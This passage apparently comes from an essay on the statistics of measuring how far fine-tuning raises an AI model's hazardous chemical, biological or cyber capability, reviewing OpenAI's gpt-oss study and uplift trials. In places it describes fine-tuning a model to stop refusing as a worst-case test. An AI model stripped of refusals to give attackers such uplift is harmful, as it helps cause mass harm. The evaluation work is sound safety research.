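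The published formula is still a reasonable choice if the result is meant to cover only the tasks tested, for example because experts picked them as the most important steps. A claim about a model's general ability in chemistry or biology needs a standard error that also accounts for the choice of tasks.

Readers also have to check how many standard errors a bar represents. The chemistry paper uses plus or minus one standard error in one chart and 95% intervals in another. A bar of one standard error in each direction gives about 68% coverage, and a 95% bar is almost twice as long. For the average share in the example, the published formula gives a one-standard-error bar from 18% to 26% and a 95% bar from 14% to 30%. The paper reports one result as 33.7 ± 3.6%, which corresponds to a 95% interval from about 27% to 41%.

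## Reading results task by task

An average describes a set of tasks well when the tasks are alike. Tests of hazardous capability often have only a few tasks, which may differ in subject, length and marking scheme. On the invented tasks A to D, the simple average share of the gap recovered was about 66 per cent, but no task's share was between 50 and 200 per cent.

Gains and losses can also cancel. If fine-tuning raises a model's score by 20 points on two tasks and lowers it by 20 on two others, the average gain is zero even though every score changed. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) makes this point about attempts to undo the effect of test questions leaking into a model's training data. The average score can return to its level before the leak even if no individual question's score does. The paper therefore averages the size of the change on each question, ignoring its direction. In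 the example above, that gives 20 points.

A point on one task may not be worth the same as a point on another. The Apodex Team's *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a test of AI agents on 97 scientific tasks, gives each task its own scoring scheme. The paper calls its average score descriptive and does not treat it as a calibrated scale across tasks.

### Choosing the weights

Any average gives each task a weight, even if the evaluator doesn't choose one. Suppose tasks A, B and C have 10 questions each and task D has 70, and the raw gains were 20, 10, 10 and −5 points. The average gain is 8.75 points if each task counts equally, but only 0.5 points if each question does, because D has 70 per cent of the questions. If experts judge that A matters as much as the other three together, and that those three matter equally, the average is 12.5 points.

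There is no single correct way to average scores across tasks. Weighting by question works well when the test's mix of questions matches the work of interest, but often the mix only reflects which questions were easiest to write. Weighting tasks equally stops a large task from dominating the average, but a task with three questions then counts as much as one with 300, even though its score is much noisier.

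One compromise is square-root weighting. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI systems by the length of the software tasks they can complete, used it to reduce the influence of large families of related tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) did the same in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, which reanalysed METR's 228 tasks from 79 families. With this weighting, a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one. Applying it to the number of questions in the invented example gives an average gain of about 4.7 points.

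The method of combining results across tasks sometimes hardly matters. *GENEB* (2026) compared 40 models of genetic sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories, the largest of which had 30 tasks. Ranking the models with equal weight per category or per task gave almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.988. But the choice reversed the result in *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), which tested a way of giving AI models feedback on computer code and measured how much text they processed on 36 tasks. For two of the models, the amount rose on the typical task but fell for the whole workload, because the method added text on small files and saved it on large ones.

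These cases differ in whether the effect varies with whatever sets the weights. An evaluator can check this by calculating the average with different sets of weights. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), a proposal for measuring general intelligence in AI, recommends publishing the equally weighted score beside a range of scores weighted by importance. Its hypothetical model scores 68 per cent with equal weights and 71 to 76 per cent with importance weights. The paper treats equal weighting as essentially harmless if the results are within 5 points of each other.

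Importance is harder to define for hazardous tasks than for ordinary ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) suggests weighting tasks by how often people use a model for them, and reporting the worst results beside the average. Weighting by use makes sense for a commercial assistant, but it would give a dangerous task almost no weight, since hardly any users attempt it. Experts have to judge which tasks matter most for misuse, and they should do so before seeing the scores, so that they can't choose weights to get the answer they prefer.

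### Leaving out tasks with small gaps

Dropping a task gives it a weight of zero. The chemistry study *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* drops any task whose gap is four standard errors or less. In the four-task table, this rule sets a cut-off of about 17 points, which removes only task C.

This helps because the average no longer includes the unstable shares that small gaps produce. If the true gap on task C is 5 points, about one in eight repetitions would measure a negative gap. Averaging over more tasks does not reliably reduce this instability. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, describes an extreme case in which the numerator and denominator are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. The mean of many such ratios is no more informative than a single one.

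A gap of 17 points barely passes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 9 to 25 points, so the gap is clearly above zero but its exact size is uncertain.

Dropping task C leaves an average that covers only tasks on which the reference was clearly ahead. The fine-tuned model got its highest score, 80, on task C, which is also the only task on which it overtook the reference. Someone deciding whether to release the weights would want to know that, and an average over A, B and D leaves it out. Evaluators should therefore say how many tasks they dropped and report the three scores for each one. They can still use the raw gain on task C, 10 points, even though they can't use its share.

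Which tasks pass also depends on the reference model and the amount of data. If a new reference scored 95 on task C, the gap would be 25 points and the task would return with a share of 40 per cent. With the old reference, collecting about 14 times as many answers from each model could cut the error of each score from 3 points to 0.8 and the cut-off to about 4.5. Task C would then pass with its share of 200 per cent, and the simple average would rise back to 66. The rule removes only gaps that are small compared with their error, so it would keep a small gap that was measured precisely.

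Luck also affects which tasks pass. A task with a true gap of 15 points would clear the 17-point cut-off in about a third of repetitions, and its measured gap would be too large every time it did. Franz warns about a similar practice, reporting a ratio only when the data yield a finite confidence interval for it. Intervals reported this way can contain the true value much less often than their stated percentage. Requiring four standard errors is considerably stricter than the rule he discusses, so the bias should matter mainly for tasks near the cut-off.

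### The highest of several results

Readers notice the task with the largest gain, but that gain may be the largest only because of measurement error. Suppose fine-tuning recovers 30 per cent of the gap on each of eight tasks, and each measured share has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. On average, the highest of the eight results will be about 41 per cent and the lowest about 19. A report could then describe one task as especially worrying and another as barely affected, even though fine-tuning had the same effect on both.

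Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Each result is as likely to be too high as too low, but a result that came out too high is more likely to finish first. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimated the size of this effect on public rankings of AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks, two of the 173 models tied for the lead at 79.2 per cent, a score estimated to be 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the test's top score in 2025 were smaller than that. Across 14 tests, the estimated excess for the leading score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

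Xu and colleagues checked their correction by splitting each test in half, ranking the models on one half and scoring them again on the other. They repeated this with 200 different splits. The leader's scores on the two halves differed by an average of 2.38 points, which the correction reduced to 0.73. Luck in these rankings came from which tasks the test included. When an evaluator compares tasks for one fine-tuned model, luck comes mostly from which answers the model gives, but the same check works. The evaluator can use half of the answers to find the most striking task and the other half to estimate the gain on it.

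A striking result on one task is also weak evidence that fine-tuning had any effect. If fine-tuning had no effect on any of 20 tasks, and each task had an independent 5 per cent chance of showing an apparent gain by luck, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one such gain. Correcting for multiple tests reduces these false positives, but it does not shrink the largest estimated gain.

An alarming result still deserves attention. Rerunning one task with new answers takes little effort, and a gain that persists is much more convincing. A large gain is also stronger evidence if experts had named the task as important in advance, because that means nobody picked it for its score.

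### When every step has to succeed

Suppose a job has five independent steps, all of which must succeed. A model that succeeds 95 per cent of the time on four steps and 10 per cent of the time on the fifth averages 78 per cent, but it completes the job only about 8 per cent of the time. A model that succeeds 78 per cent of the time on every step has the same average and completes the job about 29 per cent of the time.

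An average gain can mislead in the same way. If fine-tuning made the first model perfect on its four strong steps, the average would rise by 4 points and the completion rate would rise from 8 to 10 per cent. Raising the weak step from 10 to 30 per cent would also add 4 points to the average but would triple the completion rate to 24 per cent.

In tests of AI agents on ordinary scientific work, average scores can be high even when few tasks are completed in full. On one group of six tasks in *FrontierChallenge*, the highest average score was 94.9 out of 100, yet no system completed any of them in full. Over all 97 tasks, the highest average score was 87.9, but the best systems completed only 20. The Allen Institute for AI's *AstaBench update* (2026) describes an agent that often got through 60 to 70 per cent of the steps in a research task but completed only 3 per cent of the tasks perfectly.

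A stronger agent later took the same test. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) reports that it met 416 of 507 required items, or 82 per cent, but fully completed only 4 of 40 tasks. If the misses were random, we would expect about three complete tasks, since each task had about 13 items and 0.82 to the 13th power is roughly 0.08. An agent can therefore fail most tasks without being bad at any particular part of the work.

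Some tests build this into the marking. *KWBench* (2026), a test of professional work, scores an answer zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise the score starts at 0.40 and rises to as much as 1.0 if the answer meets less important criteria. The paper argues that a financial model with the wrong discount rate does harm however well it reads. But an AI model can improve from failing four mandatory criteria to failing one and still score zero. This hides the progress an evaluator needs to see for early warning, so it's better to report the score for each step as well as the completion rate.

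A model's weakness at one step is reassuring only if the user cannot get past that step another way. Someone who already knows how to do it, or can find help elsewhere, may need the model only for the other steps. In that case, the gains on the steps the model does well matter most, and its low completion rate when working alone is a poor measure of the risk. Multiplying scores from separate test tasks makes sense only if experts confirm that each task is necessary, because the tasks may not form a single chain.

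### A study of four fields

In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested whether an unreleased model helped people plan. They compared results across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The study did not involve fine-tuning, but it shows how much a reader can miss by looking only at a single score.

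The researchers recruited 527 participants with little or no training in the relevant field, though the group sizes they list add up to 531. Within each field, they assigned 35 to 49 people to each of three groups. One group wrote plans using ordinary internet search, and another had the model from the start. The third wrote plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. This let the researchers measure both "generative" uplift, from using the model to write a plan from scratch, and "revisionist" uplift, from using it to improve an existing plan.

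At least two technical and two operational experts rated each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed. They marked each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded, and then judged the plan as a whole. This keeps an early mistake from lowering every later mark, but a plan can get good marks on most stages and still be unworkable.

To count as "material", uplift had to be statistically significant and equal to at least 10 per cent of a measure's range, for both kinds of help. A field could meet this test on any one measure, but only the radiological field did, mainly because of technical gains when participants wrote plans from scratch. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. Chemical plans showed some operational improvement after revision, but no technical uplift.

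The results were very different on another of the study's criteria, which was how experts rated the model's instruction. They rated it expert-level or better in 69 per cent of chemical plans, 68 per cent of radiological ones, 26 per cent of nuclear ones and 19 per cent of biological ones, all above the study's 10 per cent threshold. The chemical and radiological fields scored almost the same, but only one of them showed material uplift over internet search.

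The two kinds of help, writing from scratch and revising, also produced statistically significant changes in opposite directions in at least one field. Averaging the two would have partly cancelled these changes out. Gupta and colleagues conclude that measuring only one kind gives an "incomplete and potentially misleading risk picture". They recommend evaluating each field independently and analysing technical and operational results separately.

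No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the change between first and second drafts could come from having a second day to work on them. The radiological groups were the smallest, and when any one of many measures can satisfy a rule, the one that does tends to be an overestimate. The study corrected its significance tests for the number of comparisons, but its estimate of the radiological effect could still be too high. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the ratings are expert predictions about whether they would work.

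The developer used the separate results to decide what to change. It altered the model's training and content filters in fields where the results had met or approached the threshold, most notably the radiological field, and tested again. The revised model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

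## What significance tests can show

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was both large and statistically significant. A significance test measures how easily luck alone could have produced a result, so it can help show that fine-tuning raised a score. But developers often want to claim that fine-tuning added little, and an ordinary significance test can't establish that.

### The null hypothesis and the p-value

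A significance test starts with a null hypothesis, usually that the two models do not really differ. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. By convention, researchers call a result significant if p is 0.05 or less.

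In the earlier example, a model scored 42 out of 100 before fine-tuning and 60 after. On 28 questions, only one version was right: the fine-tuned model on 23 and the baseline on 5. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of the 28 would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 23 to 5, in either direction, comes up about once in 1,100 sets of 28 tosses, so this calculation, called McNemar's test, gives a p-value of about 0.0009.

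The calculation behind that figure assumes that fine-tuning made no difference, so it is a mistake to read the figure as a 0.09 per cent chance that it made none. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found this mistake and others in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

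A small p-value doesn't show why the score rose. It would be just as small if the score had risen only because the model stopped refusing or learned the answer format.

### False alarms and misses

An evaluator can report a gain that isn't there (a false positive) or miss one that is (a false negative). If there is no real gain and the test's assumptions hold, a significance cut-off of 0.05 produces a false positive about 5 per cent of the time. The rate of false negatives depends on the size of the real gain and the number of questions. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real gain of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80 per cent power, which means missing one in five such gains.

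Those conventions allow a chance of a miss four times the chance of a false alarm, which is hard to defend in a safety test. *Relative robustness of NOEC and ECx against large uncertainties in data*, a toxicology paper, argues that regulators should worry more about misses, because any bias in decisions meant to protect the environment should be towards safety. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same argument about AI and recommend at least 95 per cent power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, so that the chance of missing such an effect is no higher than the chance of a false alarm.

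False alarms could also do harm by keeping a model from people who would benefit from it. But a developer can check a suspicious result by repeating the test before release, whereas nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

Small studies can miss large effects. Gupta and colleagues describe a RAND Corporation study in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). Assuming the teams were split eight and seven, the true difference would have had to be very large, about one and a half standard deviations, for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

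### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Suppose fine-tuning raises a score by 3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −4 to 10. The interval includes zero, so the gain is not significant (p is about 0.4). But a gain of 6 points fits the data as well as no gain, because both are 3 points from the estimate. A gain of 10 is also compatible with the data, so if 10 points would take the model past a threshold of concern, this result does not rule out that fine-tuning has done so.

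Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) write in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that mistaking "no significant difference" for "no difference" is one of the most widespread misinterpretations in science. For *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) searched one psychology journal and found the words "no effect" in 108 articles. In almost all of them, that conclusion rested on a non-significant result.

Several non-significant results can together be strong evidence of a gain. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10 have a combined p-value of 0.01. A developer who ran five small, independent tests and found a modest gain on each should therefore combine them before concluding that fine-tuning did nothing.

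Comparing significance results between fields is also unreliable. If fine-tuning adds 3 points in biology with a standard error of 1, and 3 points in chemistry with a standard error of 2, the p-values are 0.003 and 0.13. The gain is then statistically significant in biology but not in chemistry, although the measured gains are identical.

Readers who compare error bars by eye can make a related mistake, which is to assume that overlapping intervals rule out a significant difference. In the example with 100 questions, the 95 per cent intervals run from about 32 to 52 for the baseline and from 50 to 70 for the fine-tuned model, so they overlap even though the difference is highly significant. Checking the interval for the difference itself avoids this mistake.

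### Showing that a gain is small

To claim that fine-tuning adds little, an evaluator first has to choose a margin, the smallest gain that would matter. The claim has statistical support if the upper end of the gain's confidence interval is below that margin. An interval from −4 to 10 points rules out a gain of 12 points but not one of 5.

An equivalence test checks whether important differences in both directions can be ruled out. The usual method is two one-sided tests. For a margin of 5 points, the first tests the hypothesis that the true gain is at least 5, and the second tests the hypothesis that the true loss is at least 5. If the evaluator can reject both at the 5 per cent level, they can treat the models as equivalent for practical purposes. Tomek and colleagues note that this is the same as checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5.

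A non-inferiority test checks for a difference in one direction only. Drug companies use it to show that a new drug is not worse than an established one by more than a set margin. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, compares the margin with the upper end of a 95 per cent interval, which is slightly stricter than using a 90 per cent interval.

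A one-sided test usually suits fine-tuning better than a two-sided test, because a fall in hazardous capability is not a concern. The evaluator can also apply a one-sided test to F − S, the fine-tuned model's score minus the reference model's, to support a claim that fine-tuning did not make the model much more capable than the reference model.

The table shows four invented results with a margin of 5 points.

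| Measured gain | 95% interval | Significantly above zero? | Shown to be below 5 points? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.9 to 3.9 | No | Yes | Any gain is small |
| 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes | The gain is real but small |
| 12 | 6.1 to 17.9 | Yes | No | The gain is larger than the margin |
| 3 | −4 to 10 | No | No | The test can't settle it |

The second result is statistically significant but not important. This is common in large tests, because with enough questions almost any difference is significant. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found significant differences between the two languages for four models. It still called the results "practically equivalent" because no difference was larger than 4.8 points and its margin was 10. That margin may be reasonable for comparing languages, but on a hazardous-domain test, 10 points could be a large part of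 the gap between a model and the frontier.

Testing against a margin also reverses the burden of proof. An ordinary test starts by assuming no effect, so a small or careless study is more likely to produce the reassuring answer. The European *Revised guidance on the risk assessment of plant protection products on bees* instead assumes that a pesticide does harm and requires an equivalence test to reject that assumption. *The use of statistical tools in field testing of putative effects*, on genetically modified crops, describes the advantage as making those who want to demonstrate safety responsible for running large, careful experiments. Developers of open-weight models would have the same incentive, because a larger test would make it easier to show that a small gain is below the margin.

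A low upper bound on the gain is meaningful only if the test could have detected a larger one. The FDA calls this assay sensitivity. Two drugs can have similar results in a trial because both worked or because neither did. A fine-tuned model may match its baseline because the questions are so hard that every model scores near zero. Running a much stronger model on the same test can show whether the questions are too hard, and a harmless task can show whether the training failed. The FDA's guidance covers whether drugs work, not whether they are safe, but this part of its reasoning applies here too.

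### The smallest difference a test can register

Small tests can detect only large differences. If two models each answer 52 questions once and score near 50 per cent, each score has a standard error of √(0.25/52), or 6.9 points. The standard error of the difference is 9.8 points if the models' scores on individual questions are uncorrelated. To be significant at the 5 per cent level, the difference must be at least 1.96 times that, or about 19 points, which is ten more right answers. If the scores correlate at 0.5, comparing the models question by question lowers the threshold to about 14 points.

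These thresholds apply to the measured difference. If the true difference were exactly 14 points, about half of all tests would measure less than that and miss it. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test will detect with a chosen power:

smallest detectable difference = (1.96 + z) × SE of the difference

Here z is 0.84 for 80 per cent power and 1.64 for 95 per cent power. The table applies the formula to scores near 50 per cent, with one answer per question and questions that are unrelated to one another.

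| Questions | Measured difference needed, unrelated scores | Measured difference needed, correlation 0.5 | True difference detected with 80% power, correlation 0.5 | True difference detected with 95% power, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 19.4 | 25.0 |
| 100 | 13.9 | 9.8 | 14.0 | 18.0 |
| 500 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.7 |

By the standard Vaccaro and colleagues recommend, a 52-question test like OpenAI's shorter TroubleshootingBench would be adequate only if gains below about 25 points did not matter.

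The same arithmetic limits claims of safety. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5, a measured gain of zero still has an upper bound of 9.8 points, so a result near zero on such a test can't show that the true gain is below 5 points.

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, which is a lot for experts in a specialised field to write. Collecting more answers to each question is easier. In one of his examples, which has 198 questions, taking ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Evaluators can calculate this difference before running a test. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) recommends doing so when comparing a model with a compressed version of itself, and describes such comparisons as routinely underpowered.

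Even a comparison between frontier models can include too few tasks to show a significant difference. Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, tested 19 models on 60 software engineering tasks, with three attempts at each. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, passing 52.2 per cent of attempts, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46.1 per cent. This 6.1-point lead was too small to be significant under either of the two assumptions the researchers considered. If a model's attempts at the same task were as independent as attempts at different tasks, all 180 attempts would count separately and the lead would have to be 10.3 points. If the three attempts at a task always gave the same result, there would be only 60 separate results and the lead would have to be about 18 points.

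The 6.1-point lead is below even the optimistic threshold. That doesn't show the two models are equal, since the optimistic interval for the lead runs from about −4 to 16 points. Results for each task would allow a paired comparison, which might be more precise, but the public leaderboard gives only totals. Some larger differences were large enough to detect. Fable 5.2 led its predecessor, Fable 5.1, by 20.0 points, more than the conservative threshold of 17.3 for that pair.

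When a model fails every attempt at a task, the number of attempts determines how high its true success rate could plausibly be. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of prompts, a test needs at least 299 independent prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5 per cent. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, it needs about 3,000. Failure on all of a few dozen attempts is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot do a task.

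### Correcting for many comparisons

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms by requiring smaller p-values. Suppose five tasks have p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.300. Without a correction, four are significant at 0.05.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which here gives 0.01, and only the first result passes. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first failure. Two results pass. Both methods limit the chance of even one false claim to 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false claims among the results declared significant. It is more lenient, and three results pass.

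Few developers make such corrections, or even run a significance test. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) says the dominant practice is to report one accuracy figure per model and declare the higher one better. His software, evalci, takes a table of scores on individual questions and calculates the difference between two models' scores, its confidence interval and a p-value. When there are more than two models, it corrects for every comparison among them, including those the evaluator doesn't plan to report.

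Chandrahas used it to reanalyse the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and each would have been significant if tested alone. He had only total scores, so he could not compare the models question by question, which would probably have made the significance test more sensitive.

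Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real effects harder to detect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of language models as survey respondents, calculated the smallest effect it could detect with 80 per cent power from a sample of 100. This was 0.28 standard deviations for a single comparison and 0.48 after correcting for the 666 pairs among 37 models. Detecting the smaller effect after the correction would take about three times as much data.

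Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend that safety studies use lenient corrections and report p-values both with and without them. This seems right for hazardous tasks, since overlooking a real danger is much worse than rerunning a task with a doubtful result.

A claim of safety across several tasks needs no correction for multiple tests. Suppose a developer claims that fine-tuning adds less than 5 points on each of eight tasks. All eight upper bounds must be below 5, so the claim would be wrongly accepted only if a task with a true gain of 5 points or more still passed its own test. However, a harmless model can easily fail. If it has an 80 per cent chance of passing each independent test, it will pass all eight only about 17 per cent of the time.

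### Fixing thresholds in advance

An evaluator who chooses the margin after seeing the results can usually find one that the results satisfy. The EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, therefore recommends that companies set the margin in the trial protocol. It requires them to justify the choice on clinical as well as statistical grounds, and says no single rule covers every situation. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives similar advice for computing research and recommends a margin based on a practical requirement over a round number. In a fine-tuning evaluation, the obvious basis is the distance from the baseline score to a threshold of concern. If the baseline scores 50 and experts would start to worry at 60, the margin should be smaller than 10.

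*PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, reports that the researchers set their margin for negligible differences after seeing the main results, which is the wrong order. A reviewer suggested 7 points, and all five effects they checked fell within that margin. They labelled the finding exploratory because of the timing, and said that nobody had independently shown differences below 7 points to be negligible.

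Another solution is to report the smallest margin that the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the gain of 3 points with an interval from −4 to 10, that margin is about 9 points at the 5 per cent level. Readers can then compare 9 points with the size of gain they consider important. The developer still has to decide how large a gain is acceptable, and that decision is more credible if it is made before the test.

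Safety policies don't always set a numerical threshold for uplift. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for using "material uplift" as a threshold without specifying how much uplift is material. Even when a numerical threshold exists, stating it publicly could reveal sensitive details about the test. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that government AI safety institutes host a secure registry, where independent reviewers could examine a study's methods before data collection begins.

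Even when a threshold is fixed in advance, the result compared with it needs an error bar. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that in one Anthropic trial, experts with access to Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as those without it, just under the 2× threshold that Anthropic had registered beforehand. Registering the threshold made it harder to change afterwards, but an estimate of 1.97 is almost as compatible with a true ratio slightly above 2 as with one slightly below. To show that the true ratio was below 2, the trial would have needed a confidence interval that lay entirely below 2.

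## Tests published before open-weight releases

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it also published a study of how capable the model could become if someone fine-tuned it to cause harm. Other developers have since published safety reports on their own open-weight models, but two of the longest, from Meta and Reflection, contain no results for a fine-tuned version.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

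Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the more capable of the two gpt-oss models. They used OpenAI's in-house reinforcement learning methods to make one version specialised in biology and another in cybersecurity. They also made a version trained only to stop refusing, which could serve as a baseline. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing power but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

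The researchers used OpenAI's closed model o3 as the main reference. For biology, they used a version that does not refuse. For cybersecurity, they used the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7 per cent of the time. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, and it was treating a newer system, ChatGPT Agent, as "High" in biology. The researchers also tested three competing open-weight models as released: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

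### Results in biology

OpenAI ran four biology tests of its own. In the table, "tacit knowledge" means know-how that people usually learn by doing the work.

| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned model against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (multiple choice) | 80% | Below | 1 point ahead | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (short answers) | 54% | Below | Behind | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek |
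| Long-form biorisk questions | About 20% | Above | Behind | Within noise of all three |
| TroubleshootingBench (short answers) | 36.4% | Below | Behind | Significantly ahead |

The one-point lead over o3 is best read as a tie, because it reverses between two very similar versions of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts o3 first on the same test, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives o3 a lead of 1.2 points. The study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the model card used the released one, so their figures are not exactly comparable.

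On four more tests run by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model scored on average about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek with web browsing. But the model card places the fine-tuned model below o3 in "overall reliability and depth", perhaps because the card also covers agent tasks and hands-on testing by experts.

Most of the improvement in biology came from fewer refusals and from web browsing. Fewer refusals helped mainly on the long-form questions, where the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on those questions. The released model seldom refused on the other three tests, so fewer refusals can explain little of any gain on them.

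In OpenAI's own tests, rival models had no browsing tool, which complicates comparing them with gpt-oss. When Wallace and colleagues also tested the released gpt-oss without browsing, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most tests.

### Which experts count

Whether the fine-tuned model reached "expert level" depends on how OpenAI summarised the experts' scores. On the tacit knowledge test, the 80 per cent baseline is a consensus score, based on the experts' most common answer to each question. A group's most common answer is usually better than a typical member's. The 80th percentile score among individual experts was 63 per cent. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored above 63 per cent, but none beat the consensus.

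If OpenAI had used the 80th percentile for the tacit knowledge test, as it did for TroubleshootingBench, the fine-tuned model would have passed. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took ProtocolQA. The study describes the 54 per cent baseline as the 80th percentile, but the model card describes it as the consensus and gives a median of 42 per cent. All the models scored below both figures, so the discrepancy does not affect the result.

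### Results in cybersecurity

The cybersecurity version scored slightly higher than the original model on the main test, but the difference was within the confidence intervals. The test was a set of professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver has to find a hidden string by exploiting a deliberately vulnerable system. According to the model card, the fine-tuned model scored 3 points below o3.

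OpenAI also used five simulated networks, on which every model scored zero without hints. The study implies that some attempts succeeded with hints, but the model card reports no successes even then. OpenAI did not measure a human baseline, although Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges. Scores of zero could miss a small gain from fine-tuning, but they show that the models were far from completing an attack on such a network on their own, which mattered more for the release.

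Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two main sources of improvement in biology, offered little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the cybersecurity tasks. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures were general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. The researchers tried several other ways to raise the score, but none added more than 4 points or brought the model level with o3.

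They also estimated how far repeated attempts could take the model by fitting a curve to its results:

share of tasks solved within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for a model being likely to fail a task again after failing it once. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. With a p of 5 per cent, 12 attempts would solve 46 per cent of tasks if α is 1, but only 16 per cent if α is 0.5.

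For gpt-oss, the fitted curve reaches 75 per cent of the professional challenges after 367 attempts. The model card describes 16 attempts per challenge, so this is a long extrapolation. Wallace and colleagues think that hundreds of attempts may be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

### Problems with the statistics

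The study labels its cybersecurity intervals as 95 per cent. According to a footnote, the researchers resampled the model's attempts at each challenge, recalculated the score each time, and took the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results, a range that normally covers the middle 90 per cent. If the errors are roughly normally distributed, a true 95 per cent interval would be about 19 per cent wider. The small gain from fine-tuning would still fall within the intervals, but the largest gain compatible with the data would be bigger than the chart shows.

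The resampling also keeps the challenges fixed, so the intervals reflect chance variation in the attempts but not in the choice of challenges. The intervals are probably too low as well. OpenAI counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, and estimates this from 16 attempts. If a model solved a challenge once in 16 attempts, the usual estimate is 75 per cent, the chance that a random 12 of the 16 include the success. Resampling with replacement often leaves out that success, so the estimate averages only 54 per cent across the resamples.

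Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can produce skewed intervals. The skew lowers the upper end, which is the end that matters most in a safety study.

The phrase "within noise" in the biology results does not show that gpt-oss and its rivals are equally capable, because the study does not define how small a difference must be to count as negligible. The researchers say that some intervals are several points wide, which makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable.

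OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the rival models, which tends to overstate what a new release adds. This makes the main conclusion more secure, since gpt-oss appeared to add little even with that advantage. However, the comparison cannot show which model would be the most capable if all of them were fine-tuned.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. These materials covered the plan and some preliminary results. OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' comments.

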